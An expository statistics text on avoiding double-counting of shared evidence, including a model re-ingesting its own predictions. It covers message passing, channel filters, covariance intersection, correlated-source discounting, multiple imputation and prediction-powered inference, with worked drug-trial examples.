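For an estimated quantity with normal errors, the rule adds and subtracts precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose the model estimates that the drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg, with a precision of 1/4. The author combines this estimate with the result of their own equally precise trial, which is 12, and reports 10 with a precision of 1/2. If the model then treats the report as independent of its own estimate, combining the two gives 9.3 with a precision of 3/4. This result is overconfident and pulled back towards the first trial. Subtracting the shared estimate restores the correct value of 10, with a precision of 1/2.

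The rule can also remove too much evidence. If the author had reached 16 to 1 from two new trials without using the model's answer, the correct total would be 64 to 1, and subtracting 1.39 would discard the evidence from a real trial.

Readers don't need to subtract shared evidence if a source sends only what it has added. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a system in which each tracking station sends the difference between its belief before and after its own measurements. A ground station adds these differences to a common prior and gets the same result as it would from all the raw measurements. This works only if the stations agree on the prior. An author could similarly publish "our patients multiply the odds by 4" next to the final odds of 16 to 1, though a reader who saw that ratio in two papers would still have to recognise that it came from the same evidence.

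### Message passing on trees and loops

Judea Pearl's message-passing algorithm, from the early 1980s, avoids double-counting by never sending a node's own message back to it. For example, three laboratories in a chain, A–B–C, might study the same drug and write only to their neighbours. If their independent results have likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 3, the correct odds from an even prior are 24 to 1.

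Each laboratory's message to a neighbour is its own ratio multiplied by the messages from all its other neighbours. B therefore sends A the product of its own 2 and C's 3, which is 6. It sends C the product of its own 2 and A's 4, which is 8. A multiplies its 4 by 6, C multiplies its 3 by 8, and B multiplies its 2 by the 4 and 3 it received. All three reach 24 to 1. If B had sent A its complete belief of 24 to 1 and A had multiplied it by its own 4, A would have reached 96 to 1.

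In Pearl's general version, the nodes represent different variables, and each message is also computed using the probabilities that link one variable to the next. Each node still leaves the recipient's own message out of what it sends back.

This precaution fails when the graph has a loop. Suppose A and C also write to each other, and only A has evidence, a ratio of 4. In the first round, A sends 4 to both B and C. In the second, B and C pass A's message to each other. In the third, each forwards to A what the other sent. No laboratory has returned a message to its sender, but A has received its own result twice, so it multiplies 4 by 4 by 4 and gets odds of 64 to 1. If the rounds continue, the odds grow without limit.

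Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, point out that message passing is exact on graphs without loops but only approximate on graphs with loops, because it overcounts local messages there. People still use it on those graphs, for example in computer vision and error-correcting codes.

When all the nodes are estimating the same quantity, cutting links until no loops remain prevents double-counting. In the triangle, removing the link between A and C restores the correct answer without losing any evidence, since all of it can still travel through B. Graphs over many different variables are harder. The exact method merges variables into clusters until the clusters form a tree, and the computation required rises steeply with cluster size.

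### Filters that remember what they have sent

Tracking systems reach the same result by having stations send their complete beliefs and then removing the common part. For each link between two stations, a *channel filter* records the information that has passed along that link. Grime and Durrant-Whyte (1994) developed the original version in *Data Fusion in Decentralized Sensor Networks* for networks with no central computer, in which no station knows the whole layout.

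Makarenko, Brooks and colleagues, in *Decentralised Data Fusion*, work through the procedure for three stations in a chain. With the laboratories' numbers, it goes as follows:

1. A sends B its odds of 4 to 1. Both record 4 for their link, and B multiplies its own 2 by 4 to get 8.
2. C sends B its odds of 3 to 1. Both record 3, and B moves to 24.
3. B sends A its full belief of 24 to 1. A divides by the recorded 4 to get 6, which is the new part, and multiplies its own 4 by 6 to get 24.
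4. B sends C the same 24 to 1. C divides by the recorded 3 and also ends at 24.

Makarenko and colleagues show that, for a quantity that does not change, these messages are identical to those of the Hugin algorithm, a standard exact form of message passing. Hugin and the channel filter divide out old information when a message arrives. The Shafer–Shenoy algorithm, like Pearl's, instead leaves the recipient's contribution out of the message, but the final beliefs are the same.

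A separate record for each link is enough on a tree, because only one route connects any two stations. *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion*, a set of course notes, explains that the only redundant information a station can receive from a neighbour is what the two have already exchanged. If there are several routes, a station can't determine from its own records which information it and a neighbour both already have, because the same observation may have reached both through other stations.

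The notes also describe the opposite error. In a fully connected network, every station can subtract its entire previous belief before sending an update, because its neighbours have all received the same evidence. If stations in a chain use this rule, evidence reaches only immediate neighbours. B subtracts A's evidence before sending its update to C, although C has never received it, so C ends at odds of 6 to 1 instead of 24 to 1.

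A common prior can be double-counted, just like a common observation. Makarenko and colleagues warn that giving every station a copy of an informative prior can cause significant overconfidence when new observations are scarce.

If the quantity changes over time, the channel filter is exact only when the stations exchange information after every observation. Both stations are uncertain about the same movement of the target, so their errors become correlated even if they send nothing, and a record of past messages doesn't include this correlation. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) proposes an algorithm for stations with no central computer that tracks these correlations together with repeated measurements and shared priors.

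Makarenko and colleagues tested the exact message-passing algorithms in simulations with 200 stations, which first organised their links into a tree. The stations took measurements for 100 steps, then exchanged messages without measuring for another 20. Their estimates lagged behind a central computer's while measurements were arriving and caught up afterwards, for both fixed and moving targets. With a fixed target, the method still worked when each station sent messages only every fifth step, but the lag was longer.

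### Expectation propagation

Sometimes an algorithm also has to subtract its own earlier results. Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, approximates a posterior too complicated to compute directly. The exact posterior is the prior multiplied by one likelihood factor for each data point. The algorithm replaces each factor with a simpler one, usually a normal curve, and improves these replacements over several passes through the data.

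Before it uses a data point again, it removes that point's old contribution. Suppose the current approximation has a precision of 10, of which 3 came from the data point in question. The update has four steps:

1. Divide the approximation by the point's old factor, which leaves a precision of 7.
2. Multiply the remainder by the point's exact likelihood.
3. Find the normal curve with the same mean and variance as the result. Suppose its precision is 9.
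4. Divide this curve by the remainder from the first step. The new factor has a precision of 2, and the algorithm stores it for the next pass.

The total precision falls from 10 to 9 because the algorithm has revised its estimate of what the data point contributed. Without the first step, every pass would count the data again. If the prior were nearly flat, four passes would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 67%, by the coverage formula given earlier.

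The division removes the old factor exactly, but the answer is still an approximation. The normal curves only roughly match the true factors. The algorithm also fitted the other data points' factors while the old factor was in place, so they keep traces of it until later passes revise them. The passes do not always converge, and the division can produce a factor with negative precision, which is not a probability distribution on its own. Implementations often take smaller steps or skip an update to keep the calculation stable.

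The method requires a stored factor for every data point. Ordinary neural network training does not store these factors, so it cannot subtract a document's earlier effect this way.

### How data incest arises

Data incest, in which a station's own observation comes back to it as part of another station's estimate, also happens among people. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy, Namvar Gharehshiran and Hamdi, 2014) gives the example of restaurant reviews. A diner posts a poor rating. A second diner reads it, visits the restaurant and also posts a poor rating, partly because of the first. The first diner then sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation and posts another poor one.

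Hamdi and Krishnamurthy represent each person at each time as a separate node, with arrows from earlier nodes to later ones. This graph has no directed cycles, because messages can't travel back in time. But several paths can lead from one early node to the same later node. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2018), in *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing*, attribute data incest to correlations that arise where such paths intersect. Re-ingestion has the same structure, since the drug trial reaches the successor through both the old dataset and the paper that quotes the model.

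### The removal algorithm

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's algorithm is for a network administrator, such as a review site, who sees every rating and knows whose ratings each reviewer had seen. The administrator first works out how much evidence each rating adds. Because a rating is a coarse summary of the reviewer's opinion, the administrator considers all the private experiences that would have led someone with the same prior information to choose it. The rating's evidence is the probability of those experiences given each possible quality of the restaurant. A rating adds no evidence if the earlier reviews were so one-sided that the reviewer would have chosen it after any meal.

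Let νᵢ be the evidence that node i adds, on a logarithmic scale. With an even prior, the correct belief before node n adds its own evidence is the sum of νᵢ over all earlier nodes with a path to n, each counted once. But the beliefs that arrive at n are already sums of this kind, and they overlap. The algorithm therefore looks for weights that turn the overlapping sums into the correct one:

w = t (Tᵀ)⁻¹

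Here t is a row of ones and zeros that marks which earlier nodes have a path to n. T is a table of ones and zeros that marks which earlier nodes have paths to one another, counting each node as having a path to itself, and Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The inverse always exists because information travels only forwards in time.

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy give an example with five nodes, in which the weights for the fifth are −1, −1, 1 and 1. In terms of the drug, nodes 1 and 2 could be separate trials, nodes 3 and 4 could be reviews that each use both trials and add one new result, and node 5 could be a reader of the reviews. If each trial and each new result has a ratio of 4, each review reports odds of 64 to 1. Multiplying the two reviews' odds gives 4,096 to 1, which counts both trials twice. Using the weights, the reader multiplies the reviews' odds and divides once by each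 trial's ratio. This gives 256 to 1, which is correct for two trials and two new results.

### When exact removal is possible

The reader can carry out these divisions only if the trials' own odds are available. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy prove that exact removal is possible if and only if every node with a non-zero weight has a direct link to the node doing the removal. In their example, removal works if node 5 has direct links from nodes 1 and 2 as well as from the reviews, but fails if the link from node 2 is missing. Without that link, a reader may know that both reviews used the second trial, but not how strong its evidence was, and so can't tell how much to subtract.

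The graph does not have to be a tree. Evidence can reach the reader by several routes without being double-counted, as long as the reader also receives the reports it must subtract. This is a reason to keep the original trial report in a world model's dataset even after several reviews have summarised it.

In simulations, Hamdi and Krishnamurthy compared the algorithm with ordinary updating and with an ideal case in which every node had the full history of raw observations. In a 41-node network that met the condition, reviewers using the algorithm made the same choices as in the ideal case. Without the algorithm, the estimates were biased. In a star-shaped network, data incest had the largest effect on the person in the centre, who communicated with everyone else.

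The algorithm does not prevent *herding*, in which people follow earlier ratings regardless of their own experience and so stop adding information. In the star-shaped network and a random one, herding left the errors slightly larger than in the ideal case. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy also assume that the true state does not change and that the administrator knows the network. No one has such a complete map of the scientific literature, so a world model would need either recorded provenance to apply the algorithm or a method that works when the overlap is unknown.

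### Satellite retrievals in weather forecasting

Weather centres have had to subtract their own predictions from incoming data for decades. A centre starts each cycle with a short-range forecast as its prior, corrects it with new observations, and runs its model forward from the result. Many observations come from satellites, which measure radiation instead of temperature. The radiation alone does not determine the temperature at every height, so specialists combine it with a prior temperature profile to produce an estimate called a *retrieval*. If that profile came from the centre's forecast, treating the retrieval as an independent observation counts the forecast twice.

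Suppose the forecast for one height is 250 kelvin with a standard error of 1 kelvin, and the estimate from the radiation alone is 252 with the same error. The retrieval is then 251 with an error of 0.71, which is also the correct final estimate. A centre that combines the retrieval with its forecast as if they were independent gets 250.7 with an error of 0.58. That error is too small, and the estimate gives the satellite's evidence too little weight relative to the forecast.

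To remove the prior's share, the centre needs to know how strongly the retrieval responds to the true temperature. This sensitivity is called the *averaging kernel*, A:

retrieval = A × truth + (1 − A) × prior + noise

In the example, A is 0.5. The centre subtracts half of 250 from 251, which leaves 126, a measurement of half the true temperature with a noise of 0.5 kelvin. Doubling both numbers gives the estimate from the radiation alone, 252 kelvin with an error of 1 kelvin, which the centre can safely combine with its forecast.

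A real retrieval covers many heights, so A is a matrix. The centre usually can't invert A, because satellites sense broad layers of air and miss fine vertical detail. Instead, it can apply A to its own forecast and compare the result with what remains of the retrieval after the subtraction. It must also use the error due to noise alone, not the error quoted for the whole retrieval.

This method works even if the prior came from another centre's forecast. That forecast probably used many of the same observations, but the subtraction removes the prior's whole contribution, so nobody has to work out the overlap. The method requires the specialists to publish the averaging kernel A and the prior profile with each retrieval. The removal is only approximate when the radiation depends on the atmosphere in a strongly nonlinear way, because A then changes with the profile.

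Since the 1990s, major centres have increasingly avoided the problem for temperature and humidity by using the measured radiation directly. Their models calculate the radiation that the forecast atmosphere would emit, and the centres use the difference between this and the satellite's measurement to correct the forecast. Averaging kernels remain common for trace gases such as ozone and carbon monoxide, for which centres still often use retrievals.

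## Discounting sources when the overlap is unknown

A reader who doesn't know which evidence two reports share can't subtract it, but can still give the reports less weight. If the reader knows how strongly the reports' errors are correlated, a formula gives the right weight. Otherwise, the reader can use rules that avoid double-counting, but these also discard some real evidence.

### The effective number of sources

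Suppose k studies each estimate the average fall in blood pressure. Each estimate's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, perhaps because all the studies used the same brand of monitor. Since the variances and correlations are the same for every study, the best combined estimate is the plain average.

The variance of the sum of the k errors has k terms equal to v, one for each study, and k(k − 1) terms equal to ρv, for the pairs of studies counted in both orders. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

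[kv + k(k − 1)ρv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With n independent studies, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten studies with ρ = 0.3 are therefore worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. A hundred are worth 3.26, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 3.33, because averaging can't remove an error that all the studies share. In 1981, Winkler studied how to combine probability distributions from dependent sources, and Shao and colleagues credit this formula for normal errors to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler.

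Bara derives the same formula for reports that share one evidence root. If the root's error has variance σ² and each report adds an independent reading error with variance ν², then ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the root. In the simulation described earlier, both variances were 1, so ρ was 0.5 and the 32 reports provided only as much information as 1.9 independent ones.

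Estimating ρ requires cases in which the truth is known, and the estimate can easily be too low. In another of Bara's experiments, a small language model repeatedly read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. If its reading errors had been independent, ρ would have been 0.33, and any number of readings would have been worth at most three reports. But the model tended to repeat its mistakes on a given memo, so its reading errors had a correlation of 0.72. This raises ρ to about 0.81 and lowers the maximum to 1.2 reports.

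When 32 readings of one memo were treated as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value 26% of the time. Allowing for the shared memo kept this coverage at 85% or more, and also allowing for the repeated mistakes raised it to 94–95%. Bara added the second correction after seeing the first fall short, but estimated it from a separate set of memos. Summaries of one drug trial could have the same problem if many authors used the same language model to write them.

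### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows the correlation, engineers often use *covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. For independent estimates, the precisions add. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of them. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, and a weight ω between 0 and 1, the combined variance P and estimate x are

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

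x = P × [ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂]

If both estimates have a variance of 1, the cautious method gives a combined variance of 1, whatever the weight. Treating them as independent would give 1/2. The correct variance for a known correlation ρ is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.65 when ρ is 0.3. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the gap between the cautious and independent answers as the loss of precision from not knowing the correlation.

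The method never claims too much precision, and the proof is short. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two estimates. The error of the combined estimate is then

P × [ωe₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)e₂/P₂]

The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. The expected squares of e₁/P₁ and e₂/P₂ are 1/P₁ and 1/P₂. The expected square of the bracket is therefore at most ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, which equals 1/P. Multiplying by P² shows that the expected squared error is at most P, the method's reported variance. No step depends on the correlation between e₁ and e₂, so the bound holds for any correlation.

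*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) proves a general version for any number of estimates, each of which can cover several quantities. It shows that dividing each variance by its weight accounts for every possible correlation, so the estimates can then be combined as if they were independent. For two estimates with equal weights, this means doubling both variances.

Users normally choose the weight that minimizes the combined uncertainty. For a single quantity, this means keeping the more precise estimate and ignoring the other. In the earlier example, the model estimated a fall of 8 mmHg with a precision of 1/4, and an author combined this with a new trial and reported 10 with a precision of 1/2. Covariance intersection returns the author's 10, which is correct because that figure already includes the model's evidence. If the author had only quoted the model's 8, the model's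 estimate would not change. But if the author had reached 10 from new trials alone, the method would still return 10 with a precision of 1/2, when the correct answer is 9.3 with a precision of 3/4.

The method is more useful when estimates cover several quantities. For example, one study might measure the drug's effect on systolic pressure with a variance of 1 and on diastolic pressure with a variance of 9, while another has variances of 9 and 1. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 for both effects, whereas each study alone has a variance of 9 for one of them. Assuming the studies are independent would give 0.9 for both.

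*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) points out that the guarantee holds only if the input estimates don't understate their errors. Covariance intersection therefore can't correct a world model that has already counted a trial ten times. It would probably make the problem worse, because it favours whichever estimate has the highest stated precision.

Covariance intersection is also pessimistic, because it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use independent information (*State Estimation*, 2026). A variant called split covariance intersection helps when part of each error is known to be independent, because it inflates only the variance of the remaining part. Suppose two trials each have an error variance of 4, of which 3 comes from their separate patients and 1 from monitors that may share a fault. With equal weights, the variant doubles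 the monitor variance, which gives each trial a variance of 5 and the combined estimate a variance of 2.5. This is correct if the monitors have exactly the same fault. Ordinary covariance intersection would give 4, and assuming full independence would give 2.

### The cautious rule for belief functions

Denœux published a similar rule for *belief functions* in 2008. A belief function can leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing all of it between a claim and its negation. For example, a report might support "the drug works" to degree 0.6 and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted, rather than assigning it to "the drug fails".

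Dempster's rule, the standard method for combining independent reports, multiplies their uncommitted parts. If two reports each give a claim 0.6 support and leave 0.4 uncommitted, the product is 0.16, so their combined support is 0.84. Denœux's *cautious rule* takes the smaller of the two uncommitted parts instead, so the same two reports have a combined support of 0.6. If the second report had left only 0.3 uncommitted, the combined support under the cautious rule would be 0.7.

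The cautious rule is idempotent, so repeating a report changes nothing. With mixed evidence, it first breaks each belief function into simple pieces that each support one claim, takes the smaller uncommitted part for each claim, and then combines the results. Evidence against the drug therefore still counts. But agreement never strengthens a claim. Ten independent reports that each support the drug to degree 0.6 leave the support at 0.6, while Dempster's rule would raise it above 0.999.

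### Likelihoods raised to a power below one

A less drastic approach is to raise each report's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which multiplies its contribution to the log-odds by that power. The tempering described earlier is the same operation with a power above 1. At a power of one half, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 counts as if its ratio were 2. For k equally correlated normal estimates, a power of 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] reproduces the effective number exactly.

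The difficulty is choosing the power. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model assesses each piece of evidence separately and a fixed formula combines the resulting likelihoods with a prior. The model also labels each item's source, and the system keeps only one item from each group with a common source. It can then temper the remaining likelihoods by raising them all to the same power.

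Removing the grouping raised the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 8.8 to 15.8 percentage points. With the grouping in place, tempering every likelihood to half strength widened the gap slightly, to 10.1 points. One would expect this if the grouping had already removed most of the repetition, so that tempering mainly weakened independent evidence.

### Discounting within groups

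Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes a compromise between keeping one report per group and discounting everything. The scheme is for systems in which a language model reads many sources separately and a formula combines its assessments:

1. Put sources with a common origin, such as the same author or the same parent document, into one block.
2. Add up the log-likelihood ratios within each block.
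3. Multiply each block's total by 1/[1 + ρ(size − 1)], where size is the number of sources in the block.
4. Add the discounted totals to the prior log-odds.

Sources that are alone in their block keep their full weight. Wu uses blocks because a single discount for the whole collection would penalise independent sources for being part of a large one. For example, suppose five reports on the drug descend from one trial, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, and five others come from separate trials. Under Wu's scheme, the first five are worth 1.19 reports in total, and the other five bring this to 6.19. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.18, and a single discount based on it would make the ten reports worth only 3.8.

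The discount also applies to evidence against a claim, so related negative reports lower the claim's probability less than the same number of independent ones would.

Wu calls the discount a heuristic that is exact only when ρ is 0 or 1. Bara's derivation shows that it is also exact for values in between when the errors are normal and equally correlated, though not for evidence in general. Wu has not estimated ρ or tested the blocks, and the system in the paper still adds hand-set weights.

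The scheme also gives every member of a block the same discount. A verbatim copy should add nothing, but if ρ is 0.3, adding a copy to a block that contains only the drug trial raises the block's weight from 1 report to 1.54, and the model's probability from 80% to 89%. Each further copy has less effect, but together they can still raise the probability to 99%. Setting ρ to 1 would stop copies from adding weight, but would give too little weight to a paper in the same block that adds new patients. Such a paper belongs partly to the block and partly outside it, which Wu's scheme doesn't allow.

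### What caution costs

Shao and colleagues measured the loss from using several fixed rules in a setting simple enough to calculate the correct answer. A claim is either true or false, and two independent sources each issue three reports on it. Each report is right with probability 0.65. The *dependence* δ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. It is 0 if the reports are independent and 1 if they always agree.

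Each source first forms its own reading of the truth, and each of its reports then has some chance of stating the opposite. At δ = 0.3, the reading is right with probability 0.749 and each report reverses it with probability 0.199. Three reports that all call the claim true can arise because the reading was "true" and no report reversed it, or because the reading was "false" and all three did. The probability of three such reports is

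0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387 if the claim is true, and

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135 if it is false.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. On the log-odds scale, the three reports together count as 1.702 independent ones. The first counts as 1, the second adds 0.527 and the third adds 0.176.

Shao and colleagues score a rule by averaging the squared difference between its probability and the exact posterior over all possible combinations of reports. As before, this average is the increase in expected Brier loss. Its square root gives a typical gap between the two probabilities, so an error of 0.0447 corresponds to about 21 percentage points. The first row of the table gives the correct weight of three agreeing reports from one source, and the other rows give the rules' errors.

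| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct weight, in independent reports** | 3 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1 |
| Error from counting every report in full | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Error from counting only each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Error from counting each source's majority once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Error from counting every report as one fifth | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |
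| Error from removing identically worded reports | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |

Counting only a source's first report is exact when its reports always agree, but at δ = 0 the error is larger than the worst error from counting every report. It is more accurate than counting every report at δ = 0.6 and less accurate at δ = 0.3. This rule accounts for almost all of the 0.044 that two language models lost in the earlier result by following an instruction to count each source once.

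Much of that error comes from keeping the first report. When a source's three reports split two to one, one report from each side cancels exactly, and the remaining report is worth one full report for any δ below 1. The first report is the dissenting one a third of the time, and the rule then moves the probability in the wrong direction. Counting the majority view once avoids this. It has a smaller error than the first-report rule at every level below 1, and a smaller error than counting every report at 0.3 and above.

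The formula for normal errors gives agreeing reports roughly the correct weight, 1.875 instead of 1.702 at δ = 0.3 and 1.364 instead of 1.274 at δ = 0.6. It is less accurate when sources disagree. At δ = 0.3, a block discount like Wu's would count a two-to-one split as 0.625 of a report, but the correct weight is 1.

If every report counts as one fifth, three agreeing reports are worth 0.6 of a report in total. This is too little even if they are copies of one another, which should together count as one report. Removing identically worded reports also fails, because it merges independent reports that happen to use the same sentence and misses information repeated in different words.

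These figures are for three reports per source. A world model's popular answer could come back to it as evidence hundreds of times, and if the model counted each return in full, its log-odds would be off by far more than in this test.

### The right weight for a returning prediction

In the drug example, the successor already has the first trial and starts at odds of 4 to 1. It should give a weight of zero to a verbatim quotation of the older model's 80%, and a weight of one to a new, independent trial with a likelihood ratio of 4. The research group that started from the older model's answer and added a small trial published odds of 8 to 1, but only a factor of 2 is new. Since 2 is the cube root of 8, the successor should give the group's paper a weight of one third.

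If the successor gives every text a weight of one third, it treats the group's paper correctly. But the quotation raises its probability from 80% to 86%, when it should have no effect, and the new trial also raises it only to 86%, when it should raise it to 94%. A lower weight would reduce the error from the quotation but increase the error from the trial. A uniform weight also doesn't limit the effect of repetition. Ten quotations at one third each would raise the odds to about 400 to 1.

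Keeping only the strongest report, as covariance intersection does for a single quantity, correctly leaves the odds at 4 to 1 for the quotation and moves them to 8 to 1 for the group's paper. But this rule discards the new trial, because the trial is no stronger than the evidence the successor already has.

A reasoner that can assign a probability to each possible origin of a report should average over them. In the earlier example, where a trial report was equally likely to be old or new, the correct odds were 6 to 1. The report multiplied the odds by 1.5, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of 0.29. That weight is best while the reasoner can't tell whether the report is old or new. If it finds out, it should change the weight to zero if the report is old or one if it is new.

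## Using predictions as data with a correction

An analyst who knows which entries in a dataset are predictions can use several statistical methods to include them without counting them as extra observations.

### Filling each gap once

Suppose a trial enrols 100 patients, but 50 miss the final blood pressure reading for reasons unrelated to the drug. If individual responses have a known standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the average of the 50 recorded responses has a variance of 100/50, or 2.

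The analyst could fill the 50 gaps with a model's predictions. The model draws a plausible average response, given the real readings, and then draws 50 patients' responses around it. The completed table has 100 rows, so standard software reports a variance of 100/100, or 1, as it would for 100 real patients. *The `Why' behind including `Y' in your imputation model* (2023) describes the same fault in regression, where software that treats the filled-in values as fixed understates the true variance.

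The estimate has become less accurate. The average of the 50 drawn patients varies around the average of the real ones with a variance of 4, half from uncertainty about the drug's effect and half from differences between patients. Because the drawn patients make up half of the table, a quarter of that variance is added to the variance of the overall average, raising it from 2 to 3. The reported variance is 1, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true effect only 74% of the time.

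### Rubin's rule

In multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin developed, the analyst fills the gaps M times with fresh draws, analyses each completed table separately and averages the M estimates. Rubin's rule gives the variance of that average:

total variance = average within-imputation variance + (1 + 1/M) × between-imputation variance

The within-imputation variance is what the software reports for one completed table. The between-imputation variance measures how much the estimates differ from table to table.

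Suppose five completed tables give average falls of 8.6, 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 11.4 mmHg. The combined estimate is 10.0, and the within-imputation variance is 1 for every table. The squared deviations from 10.0 add up to 4, and dividing by M − 1 gives a between-imputation variance of 1. The total variance is 1 + 1.2 × 1, or 2.2, so the standard error is 1.48 mmHg.

*MISNN* (2023) derives the rule by applying the law of total variance, used earlier for simulated patients, to the missing values. The rule includes the extra 1/M because five tables only approximate the average over all possible tables. With a very large number of tables, the total falls to 2, the variance of the 50 real readings alone. The standard error now reflects that the imputed patients added no information.

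Imputation is more useful when patients lack one value but have others. If patients who missed the final reading had attended a visit in the second week, imputing that reading could add evidence from the visit to the analysis.

### The missing-information principle

The same accounting works in terms of Fisher information, which for a normal average is one divided by the variance. All 100 readings would have provided information of 1, and the 50 recorded ones provide 0.5. The missing-information principle, which *A Latent-Variable Formulation of the Poisson Canonical Polyadic Tensor Model* (2025) credits to Orchard and Woodbury in 1972, says that

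observed information = complete-data information − missing information.

*Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) defines the missing term through the *score*, the slope of the log-likelihood, which measures how strongly the data support raising or lowering an estimate. The missing information is the average variance left in the complete-data score once the observed data are known. In the trial, each missing patient contributes 0.01 to this variance, so 50 of them contribute 0.5. Subtracting that from the complete-data information of 1 leaves observed information of 0.5. Half of the information is therefore missing, and with many imputations, half of Rubin's total variance also comes from differences between the imputed tables.

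*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) works out how much information incomplete patient records provide when there are two correlated measurements, an outcome and a predictor whose distribution is already known. If their correlation is ρ, a patient with only the outcome provides 1 − ρ² of a complete patient's information about the average outcome. A patient with only the predictor provides none. Suppose ρ is 0.6, half the patients are complete, a quarter have only the outcome and a quarter have only the predictor. The data then provide 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 66%, of the information they would if every patient were complete. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions would leave the figure at 66%, even if the predictions were quite accurate.

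### When the draws vary too little

Rubin's rule can only account for uncertainty that is reflected in the draws. *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026) lists the usual conditions for the rule, which include *proper* imputation and an imputation model compatible with the later analysis. If the model and the analysis are incompatible, the rule can overstate or understate the variance.

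Imputation is proper only if each round of draws reflects uncertainty about the model's own parameters. A frozen model that draws all its patients around one fixed average fails this condition. In the trial, its between-imputation variance would be 0.5 instead of 1. Even with unlimited tables, the total variance would be 1.5 instead of the true 2, and 95% intervals would contain the true value about 91% of the time.

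*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that intervals based on a language model's repeated answers are likely to be too narrow, because the differences between the answers don't necessarily reflect the full uncertainty about the missing values.

### Prediction-powered inference

Multiple imputation relies on the model that fills the gaps. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how wrong the predictions are and makes no assumption about how the model produced them. The method needs a small *labelled* sample, with measured outcomes, and a large *unlabelled* sample, with the same kinds of background data but no outcomes. The model predicts the outcome for everyone in both samples.

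To estimate an average outcome, the analyst takes the average prediction over the N unlabelled cases and adds the average of (outcome − prediction) over the n labelled ones. The second term, which corrects the model's average error, is the *rectifier* with its sign reversed. The variance of the result is

(variance of the prediction errors) / n + (variance of the predictions) / N.

In the drug example, suppose there are 100 labelled patients and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The model predicts an average fall of 12 mmHg for the unlabelled patients, but it overestimates the fall in the labelled patients by an average of 2 mmHg, so the corrected estimate is 10 mmHg. If the predictions have a variance of 64 and their errors a variance of 36, the corrected estimate has a variance of 36/100 + 64/10,000 = 0.3664 and a standard error of 0.61 mmHg. An estimate from the labelled patients alone would have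 a standard error of 1.0 mmHg.

An analyst who treated the 10,000 predictions as measurements would report 12 mmHg with a standard error of 0.08. The corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 273 measured patients, and more predictions could not raise that number above 278, because the prediction errors on the labelled patients limit the precision. The gain in precision comes from the unlabelled patients, whose background data are real observations of the population. In the previous example, the predictor's distribution was already known, so extra patients with only that measurement added no information.

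Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating the share of galaxies with spiral arms, using 1,364,122 images that volunteers had labelled. They kept the labels for a random sample and hid the rest. The method needed 189 labelled images to show that more than 20% of the galaxies had spiral arms, while an analysis without predictions needed 449. The reduction in labels depends on the quality of the predictions, and it was smaller in a study of gene expression, where the method needed 764 labels instead of 900. In every application they tried, treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that missed the true value.

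### Poor predictions and reused labels

Bad predictions can make the corrected estimate worse than one from the labelled data alone. If the predictions in the drug example had the same variance of 64 but were unrelated to the outcomes, the errors would have a variance of 164 and the standard error would rise to 1.28 mmHg. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions according to their quality, so useless ones get almost no weight.

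A more serious problem arises if the model was trained on the labelled patients. A model that had memorised their outcomes would make no errors on them, so the correction would be zero however wrong the model was about everyone else. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require a model that is independent of the labelled data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) relaxes this condition for analysts who have no other data to train on. The analyst trains several models, each on all but one part of the labelled sample, and measures each model's errors on the part left out. This uses the labels more efficiently than reserving some permanently for training.

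Several later versions use Bayesian ideas. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the average prediction and the average error separate posteriors, then combines them into an interval for the outcome. *FAB-PPI* (2025) puts a prior on the average error. Its intervals keep their stated coverage whatever the prior, and they are narrower when the observed prediction quality is likely under that prior.

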